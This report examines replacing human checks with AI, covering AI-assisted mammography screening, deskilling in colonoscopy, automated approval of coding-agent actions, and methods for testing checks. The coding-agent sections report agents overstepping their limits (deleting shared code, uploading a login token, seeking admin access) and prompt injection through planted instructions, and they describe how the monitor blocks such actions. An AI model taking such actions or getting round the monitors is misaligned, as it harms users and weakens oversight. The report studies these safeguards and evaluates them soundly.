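The trial was designed to show that reading with AI was not unacceptably worse than double reading. Finding no significant difference would not be enough to show this. With 1,000 women in each group, for example, researchers would expect about two interval cancers per group, and would probably find no significant difference even if reading with AI doubled that number.

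A non-inferiority trial deals with this by setting a margin in advance, which is the largest worsening the researchers would accept in return for the benefits. MASAI's margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers. The trial would pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups lay below 1.2, which would rule out a larger increase.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, and the trial narrowly met its criterion for success.

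| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the rates) | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% (76.4–84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3%) |
| Specificity: share of healthy women cleared | 98.5% (98.4–98.6%) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6%) |
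| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

The result is compatible with a range from 70 fewer to 28 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, based on the absolute figures in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Whether a possible 28 more is acceptable is a value judgment. Lång and colleagues chose the 20% margin by weighing interval cancers against workload. A country with plenty of radiologists might have chosen a 15% margin, under which this trial would not have shown that AI was good enough.

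Some coverage overstated the evidence. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) introduced the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The AI group did have 12% fewer, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance. Gommers wrote that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but the numbers are small.

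The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but extra diagnoses may account for part of it. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, counting interval cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 were probably cancers that would have come to light later, overdiagnosed cancers, or a mixture of the two. If all 65 were harmless, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to about 77%.

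Early detection probably explains most of the extra cancers. Hernström and colleagues found that they were mainly small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Each group had only three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because they should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI found them early.

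### What the trial leaves open

The MASAI trial both removed the second reader for most women and gave the remaining reader help from AI. It shows that the two changes together were about as safe as double reading, or safer. It can't show that the second reader had become useless, because no group had both AI and two radiologists for every image. Two readers with AI might have found still more cancers.

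The trial also took place in one region of Sweden, with one AI program and one make of X-ray machine. Sweden recalls fewer women than many other countries. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and those with two years or less could not read alone. A programme with less experienced staff might do worse. Companies also update their software, so a hospital may buy a version that nobody has tested in this way. The researchers are storing the trial's mammograms so they can test new versions on them.

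AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that the study "does not support replacing health care professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still has to read each image. Radiologists and AI can miss different cancers, and the results give slight evidence of this. The AI group had fewer lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, than the other group (31 against 40), although the difference could be due to chance.

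### Other countries, and images that nobody reads

Other studies have also found more cancers with AI, but they did not all remove a reader.

| Study | Radiologists per image in the AI group | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One, or two at the highest risk | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| PRAIM, Germany | Two | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | One | 5.7 and 5.0 |
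| Screening in Denmark | One or two | 8.2 and 7.0 |

The German and Danish figures come from a review, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. PRAIM covered about 463,000 women but did not randomise them, and radiologists chose when to use the AI. The Danish study compared results before and after AI was introduced, so other changes may have contributed. South Korea's programme already used a single reader, so there was no second reader to remove. Another review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, averages results from three of the prospective trials but advises against using the average because the trials addressed different questions.

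The same review describes ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study in which AI and two radiologists examined the same images. One radiologist with AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found 2% fewer, which was within the study's non-inferiority margin. But radiologists also read every image and discussed the suspicious ones, so no one's care depended on AI alone.

Britain is preparing a much larger trial, EDITH, which will involve 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether AI can replace the second reader, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns in *Real potential but not a quick fix* that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

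A more radical plan is to let AI clear the lowest-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a simulation on past mammograms in which this reduced the reading workload by 17% but left 1% of the examinations that showed cancer unread.

MASAI's early results suggest that AI could save much more reading time. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists read 30,464 sets of images with scores from 1 to 7 and found six cancers in them. That is about 100 hours of reading per cancer, more than twice the time needed to find one through a second reading. If nobody had read those images, the AI group's remaining workload would have fallen by about two-thirds. Screening would still have found 238 cancers, compared with 203 in the double-reading group.

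However, those six are only the cancers that somebody noticed. The readers knew the scores were low and may have looked less carefully. In earlier studies of the same program, more than half of interval cancers had scores below 10, so a low score does not guarantee safety. Some women report a lump when they come for screening, and a screening programme without human readers would still need somebody to act on that. A trial of this plan would have to count interval cancers among women whose images no person had read.

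### What happened to colonoscopists who worked with AI

Reading mammograms may also keep radiologists able to work without AI. The best-known evidence that doctors can lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI marks suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate on days without AI was 22.4%.

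Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. But they did not randomly choose which doctors got used to AI, and several other things changed at the same time:

- Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could matter.
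- The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the doctors may have been tired or rushed.
- The centres that started with the highest rates fell furthest, as they would if luck had raised their first results. Luck is a poorer explanation for why all four centres fell.

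Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months. A change of habit seems more plausible and might be easier to reverse. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%. AI may have made up for only part of a real decline in the doctors' performance. But rates would also have fallen both with and without AI if the patients had fewer adenomas.

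*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The study counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, which may or may not be an adenoma, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

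| Patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, once used to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after it stopped using AI than before it started. Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. However, a loss could have gone undetected, because some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase and they may have improved with practice over the two years or so.

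### Does reading keep radiologists skilled?

MASAI provides a little evidence that using AI did not make radiologists much worse at reading without it. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so they worked without AI about half the time. If their unaided reading had become much worse, they should have found fewer cancers in the double-reading group than the programme found before the trial. They found 5.0 per 1,000, about the same as before. But radiologists in a hospital that used AI for every reading would not get this regular practice at unaided reading.

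Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that hospitals should plan for such a shift in skills instead of retreating from AI. They recommend scheduled work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Separate records would help, because a hospital would otherwise learn of a decline only when the software failed. Practice alone might not prevent a decline. The Polish doctors also worked regularly without AI, so if their decline was real, alternating was not enough to stop it. In their reply to the letter, Budzyń and colleagues call their study "hypothesis-generating".

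The amount of practice matters as well. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would read about 2,800 if AI removed 44% of the work and the hospital kept all its readers. The hospital could instead keep fewer radiologists and give each 5,000, but then fewer people could take over if the AI failed. Low-risk images seem to offer little practice at recognising cancer, since only about one in 5,000 is a cancer case, but they do offer practice at recognising healthy tissue, which helps radiologists avoid false alarms.

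AI may help train beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that colonoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on their own, though the study covered only six doctors. In the MASAI breast screening trial, however, radiologists with two years' experience or less could not read alone. A hospital that adopts the same rule will still need second readers while its new radiologists gain that experience.

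## Replacing user approval of AI agents' actions

In the Swedish screening trial, AI took over most of the second readings, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. Some makers of coding agents have gone further and let AI approve actions that no person has reviewed. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do programming work by itself, such as editing files and running commands. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, normally asked the user for approval before doing anything that might cause damage until August 2026, when Anthropic made an automated check the default.

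In Anthropic's own experiment, the check caught 89% of dangerous commands and people caught 13.6%. A careful person guarding their own work would probably catch more. But the experiment is good evidence that people who click through dozens of prompts get little protection from them.

### What an approval prompt is meant to stop

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, edits a file and runs the test again. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in Claude Code's manual mode the agent pauses before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The user sees the proposed action and allows or refuses it.

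The pause matters because a command can do harm that nobody will find by reviewing the finished code. It can delete a database or send a password to a stranger without changing a line of the program. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might try something dangerous:

- It goes beyond what the user wanted while trying to help.
- It misjudges what a command will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a private test copy.
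- Someone has planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.
- The model pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic logs such incidents among its own staff. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted other versions of the code from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

### How often users say yes

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns off nearly all permission prompts, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

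Amazon found much the same with its own agent, Kiro. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that in one week users approved 97.1% of requests and started 13.4% of sessions with approval prompts turned off.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless, as the first section explained. The contrast with plans may point to carelessness, but a plan also gives the user far more to disagree with than a command to run some tests. Steady approval does not show that users trust the agent, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that steady approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

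Developers' own accounts are more telling. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, in which 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said this. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after controlling for how much each person used agents. The sample was not representative, but people rarely exaggerate this sort of fault.

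User review sometimes fails because the approval prompt gives the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files.

### How the automated check works

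Anthropic calls its replacement auto mode. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, go ahead at once. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect later.
2. For most other actions, a separate language model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into approval.
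3. The model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it sees no problem, the action runs.
4. If it does see a problem, it considers the action again with more careful reasoning and then allows or blocks it.
5. When it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and either looks for a safer way or asks the user.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

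The check is meant to block actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's own systems. For example, when an agent at Anthropic was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control, the check stopped it.

The second stage makes the check practical to use. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, but the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

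From 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and later versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan. The clearest gain is for people who had been working with no check. However, Anthropic did not change existing settings, so someone who had turned the prompts off may only have been asked once whether to switch.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

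Anthropic compared how auto mode and 1,053 paid testers handled the same dangerous commands. It hired the testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved.

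| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals, the 800, and the 6, and the other two figures follow by subtraction. These testers would have added little as a second check, because they caught only about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed. If a command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped.

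People also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, so 5% is not much better than refusing at random. The check's catch rate stayed level however long the session lasted. Some of the human decline may occur because the people who click fastest see the most prompts, but it also fits other evidence of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed agents' finished code approved more of it over time and commented less.

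The experiment measured only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The low rate of false blocks in March makes it unlikely that auto mode did well simply by blocking a lot of commands.

### Would real users do better?

Anthropic designed and reported this study, and it has a commercial interest in the result because auto mode lets its agents work for hours without a person. The research company's role in recording the answers reduces this concern a little. A bigger problem is that the testers were not protecting their own work. Someone who would never let an agent delete a real customer database may not care about one in a test environment, and some testers may have correctly reasoned that nothing there was worth protecting.

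In a smaller experiment, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, about three times the rate in Anthropic's study. But half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to be suspicious. They also had little time to form a habit of approving in 12 decisions, whereas in real work a dangerous request may come after a hundred routine ones.

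Hossain and colleagues also tested a prompt that repeated the user's original instructions, showed the steps that had led to the request and stated what would happen if the user agreed. With this prompt, people approved only 24% of the unsafe requests, so companies could improve human approval without automating it. However, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, so a prompt like this suits a few important decisions better than many minor ones. The study was small and exploratory, and most of the improvement came from giving people more information, not from the way the prompt arranged it.

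Even with the best of these prompts, people's catch rate was 76%. Auto mode's was 89%, but the figures come from different tests, so they don't show which is better. They do suggest that a well-informed person making a few decisions compares far better with auto mode than Anthropic's testers did.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used a language model to grade each session by how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for example, counted as serious harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

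This evidence avoids the problem of testers with nothing to lose, but it has a selection problem because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 100,000 sessions ran in each mode and 63 in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the others, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic did not publish the numbers that would rule this out.

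The users were different as well. Auto mode was still optional, so people chose which mode to use, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work. If users followed that advice, commands could do more damage in the manual sessions. Those sessions may also include harm from commands that ran without a prompt because a user's own rule allowed them. Auto mode ignores the broadest of those rules, which may be an advantage, but a different one from judging commands better than a person does.

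The comparison is still some evidence that manual approval was not a strong protection, since if it had been, one would expect the opposite pattern in the figures. The experiment is stronger evidence because the check and the testers at least faced the same commands.

### The real actions that the check missed

The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous. Real agents often take actions that would be fine if the user had asked for them, which are harder to judge. In March 2026, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The check might also miss a larger share of new cases, because Anthropic had used the same 52 to tune its first stage. However, Anthropic has changed the check since then.

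In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who reads the approval prompt has an advantage here because she knows what she meant. These 52 cases can't show how large that advantage is, because Anthropic collected them partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, a selection that favours human reviewers.

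*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of the checks in three agents, including Claude Code. The checks approved most actions beyond the task's intended limits when the user had not stated those limits, but far fewer when the user had. Willison, a programmer who follows these tools closely, accepts in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that nobody can safely click "OK" every few steps. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

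### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI had made a similar change in April. Its agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, which is an area with restrictions that the computer enforces. Codex can edit certain folders and run local commands there, but it needs approval for anything beyond the sandbox, such as connecting to the internet. With Auto-review, a second agent approves or denies those requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

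*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user.

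| | Claude Code | Codex | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check examines | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Actions that none of the user's rules cover |
| What halts or overrides it | Three blocks in a row or 20 in a session bring back manual approval | Three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, interrupt the agent | Three blocked steps in a row bring back prompts |
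| Published catch rate | 89% of planted commands, 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of invented cases of an agent going too far | None |

OpenAI's figure of 90.3% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 89% because the cases were different, and OpenAI did not report how people did on its cases. Its test for needless refusals also treats users' approvals as correct. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. If some of those employees clicked without reading, some of the 0.9% that auto-review refused may have been good refusals, and some of the 99.1% may have been mistakes by both the employees and auto-review.

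The sandbox is a useful difference because it limits the damage the agent can do even when the reviewer is wrong. But it doesn't protect the user's files inside the sandbox, where the agent can act without review. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

Amazon's version for Kiro, introduced in November, can also hand a decision to the user when the reviewing model's result is uncertain. This happened for about 2% of the actions it reviewed inside Amazon. Users who see only the uncertain cases have more reason to read them, though Amazon has not published evidence that people judge them well. The feature is off by default.

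### What users lose besides the chance to refuse

Permission prompts stopped dangerous commands, but they also showed users what the agent was doing at each step. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers' most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, mentioned by 65%. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A check that detects only dangerous actions will not stop an agent from spending hours building the wrong thing.

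Users of auto mode can still watch the agent, interrupt it, and ask for a plan before it starts. Reviewing the plan is probably the better way to catch a misunderstanding, since users reject so many plans. But a plan describes what the agent intends to do, so the user may still not know what it did.

Reading everything afterwards is hardly practical. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Developers could log or audit their agents' actions instead, but only 20% of those in Wu and colleagues' survey said they did. Users who approved prompts without reading them have lost little, but careful users learned something from each prompt and may now find it harder to repair the damage when an agent breaks something.

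Responsibility is also less clear. When a user approved a command that deleted a customer's data, there was no doubt who had allowed it. In auto mode, the user has only chosen a setting or left the default in place. The company that built the check knows far more about its weaknesses, but the user knows what is at stake and gave the agent access to the data. The old arrangement wasn't especially fair either, because it blamed someone who had clicked "approve" for the eightieth time that afternoon for allowing a command that might have been hard to understand.

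A person who makes a decision may still be following the AI agent's judgment. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent. At each of several points, the agent favoured one of two reasonable options, chosen by coin toss. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their decisions. Their choices were not mistakes, because both options were defensible. But an analyst's signature would identify who was answerable for the recommendation, not whose judgment it reflected.

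### Keeping a person for production changes

Anthropic does not recommend auto mode for everything. In March it wrote that the check was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who approved every action carefully. In August, despite the results of its experiment, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Customers are using these systems, and mistakes in them are damaging and may be permanent.

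In the survey, 65% of developers said an agent should check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But somebody has to recognise such a change before it happens, and a user who is used to auto mode may forget to leave it. Claude Code users can deal with this in advance by writing a rule that always brings up a prompt for particular tools, whatever mode they are in.

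Such prompts would at least be rare, so users should be less tired of them. That alone won't make users review commands carefully, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Users would also need to see what the command will do and have half a minute to think about it.

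## How to test, shorten or replace a check

Anthropic planted dangerous commands among harmless ones and found that its approval prompts stopped few of them. Other organisations can run a similar test before they change a check. They can then test the substitute, reduce the amount of checking, and decide in advance what would make them restore the old step. They first need to list everything the step does, as researchers did for the second pilot, because none of these methods will protect a function that nobody has noticed.

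### Measure the present check with seeded faults

Airports have long used seeded faults, which are known faults inserted on purpose. Officers who X-ray cabin bags almost never see a real bomb, so nobody can judge them by the bombs they find. Software therefore adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of an ordinary passenger's bag. The officer presses a button if something looks suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the software had added the threat. If it had, the officer examines the bag again without the added picture.

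Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at a European airport. To check whether the scores reflected how well officers find real threats, they compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers with higher scores did better in the covert tests. If an officer with a given score would be expected to find 79% of the real items, an officer scoring one standard deviation higher would be expected to find about 85%.

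The scores overstated how often officers find real items, though. Officers found 79% of the real items overall but a higher share of the false ones, perhaps because some of the pictures look artificial. Officers may also recognise pictures they have seen before. A manager can use such scores to compare officers or to notice a decline, but a score of 90% does not mean that officers catch 90% of real items.

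The result also depends on how hard the seeded faults are to find. By the study's estimates, an officer with an 82% chance of finding a gun in the easiest covert tests would have had a 35% chance in the hardest. The airport reviewed its difficulty ratings after each test, so a miss may have led it to rate an item as harder than it was. Even so, an organisation that seeds only obvious faults will get a reassuring result even if its check is poor.

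A hundred seeded faults give a fair idea of how a whole department performs. If reviewers catch 80 of them, the true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. Judging individual reviewers takes more faults. At the airport, about 100 false threats per officer were enough to roughly separate stronger from weaker performers. Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard when a score has consequences for the officer, and meeting it took more than 200 false threats per officer on average.

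Seeding changes the check as well as measuring it. People tend to overlook things they rarely see, and at this airport a false threat appeared in about one bag in 35, which probably kept officers more alert. If the airport stopped seeding, the catch rate might fall. Officers who see only false threats may also relax when the system reports that a suspicious shape is not one of its own pictures, although that is when the threat could be real. Covert tests with real objects help to prevent this.

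A pharmacy that tests a reviewer by planting a wrong dose, or a software team that does so by planting a security hole, has to make sure that somebody removes the error if the reviewer misses it. A test picture on a screen doesn't need this safeguard because it cannot hurt anyone.

### Run the substitute beside the old step

In parallel running, the substitute is applied to the same items as the old check, but the old check's result still determines what happens to them, so a bad substitute can do little harm during the trial. ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish study in which AI and two radiologists examined the same mammograms, was close to this arrangement.

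Before employees can use a new model for daily work, OpenAI replays logs of its coding agent's past work to see how the model tends to behave, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Replaying logs is safe and takes few resources, but a new model might have acted differently at an early step, and the log cannot show everything that would have followed.

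The most informative cases are those where the old check and its substitute disagree. If the old check rejects an item and the substitute passes it, somebody has to find out whether the item was faulty. Items that only the substitute rejects need the same investigation, since they show what the old check has been missing. The reviewers should not see the substitute's answers, or they may start to follow them. Ideally, the person who settles a disagreement should not know which check gave which answer.

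When both checks pass an item, either it is sound or both have missed the fault. A formula that biologists use to count wild animals can help to estimate how many faults there were in all:

estimated total = (faults the old check caught × faults the substitute caught) ÷ faults both caught

This works only if the two checks are independent. Otherwise the estimate can be wrong, as it is for the benchmark of 1,000 known software bugs in the section on software changes. Human reviewers caught 500 of the bugs and the best AI reviewer caught 719, including 398 that the humans also caught. The formula gives a total of 903 bugs. Together the two caught 821 different bugs, so the formula implies that both missed 82, when they actually missed 179.

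Running the old and new checks in parallel costs more than running either alone, and it cannot show how people will behave once the old step has gone. A programmer who knows that a colleague will still read the code has no reason yet to become more or less careful. To see how behaviour changes, an organisation has to remove the step for some items and compare the harm with that among items that keep it, as the Swedish MASAI trial did with interval cancers.

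### How many faults a test needs

A substitute that catches every fault in a trial may still miss some in use. The rule of three gives an upper limit for how often. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If the complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% limit for its risk is about 3/n.

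The same rule applies to missed faults. If a check misses a share m of faults, its chance of catching all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) ≈ −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m ≈ 3/n.

An organisation that wants to show that a substitute check misses fewer than 1% of faults needs to test it on 300 faults without a miss. If the substitute misses one, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of faults tested, and the organisation needs about 475 faults to reach the same 1%.

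The test needs 300 faults, so if one item in 1,000 is faulty, it needs about 300,000 ordinary items. A department that handles 1,000 items a week would take almost six years to process that many. Somebody must also know about all 300 faults. Any fault that both checks miss during parallel running is left out of the count, which makes the substitute look better than it is.

Seeded faults avoid both problems, because the organisation can plant 300 of them and knows where they are. But the 1% limit then applies only to faults like the ones it planted. A sensible plan might use seeded faults to measure the catch rate and parallel running to find the kinds of fault nobody thought to plant.

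The rule can mislead when an organisation combines two checks. If each check caught all 300 faults in a test, the rule gives each an upper limit of 1% on its miss rate, and multiplying the limits gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits makes the result more pessimistic than the separate limits are. If both checks missed 1% of faults, the chance that both would pass their tests is about 0.25%, compared with 5% for one check. But the 0.01% may be far too low if the checks are not independent.

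### Sort by risk and audit what goes through

Even a good check can take too much time or money to use on everything. An organisation can sort its work into tiers by how much harm a fault could do, give the higher tiers more review, and audit a random sample of the items it cleared without full review. OSHA's guidance to chemical plants suggests such tiers. For a minor, well-understood change, a checklist and one authorised person may be enough. A complex change may need a formal hazard study and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

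Suppose a software company makes 1,000 changes a month. If it fully reviewed the riskiest 50 and audited 5% of the other 950 (about 48), it would do about 98 reviews instead of 1,000.

Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 changes are faulty and that reviewers notice every fault in the changes they read. How many they find depends almost entirely on the sorting:

| How well the sorting works | Faults in the top 50 | Faults in the other 950 | Faults found, on average |
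|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 16 | 4 | 16.2 |
| No better than chance | 1 | 19 | 2.0 |
| Every fault looks low-risk | 0 | 20 | 1.0 |

Good sorting lets the company find about four-fifths of the faults with a tenth of the work. If the sorting is useless, the company finds a tenth of the faults, the same as it would by choosing 98 changes at random.

The audit mainly tests how well changes are sorted into tiers. It finds few faults, and if it takes place after release, even those may already have done harm. Each audited change represents about 20 that nobody read, so one fault in the audit suggests about 20 in the whole tier. A company that repairs only the fault it found probably leaves others in place and does not correct the sorting that let them through.

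A clean audit is weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, finding no faults in 48 changes is consistent with a fault rate of up to about 6%, or nearly 60 faulty changes among the 950. Even if the sorting were no better than chance, the audit would find no faults in 37% of months. The company would have to combine about a year of clean audits, with the sorting rules unchanged, to show that fewer than 0.5% of cleared changes were faulty.

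Sorting changes into tiers is most likely to go wrong when people who want to avoid a review choose the tier. FIGG, for example, exempted its own repair of the Florida bridge from review by deciding that it was not a design change. It is safer for someone other than the author to set the tier, and to choose the audit sample only after the work is finished. The author then still has a reason to take care, because any change might be audited.

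### Approve a class of changes in advance

Some changes are so similar that reviewing each one repeats the same work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers of AI devices get approval for a whole set of future changes at once. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the agency's advice on these plans. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should cover three things:

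- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- how it will develop, test and introduce them;
- what effect they could have.

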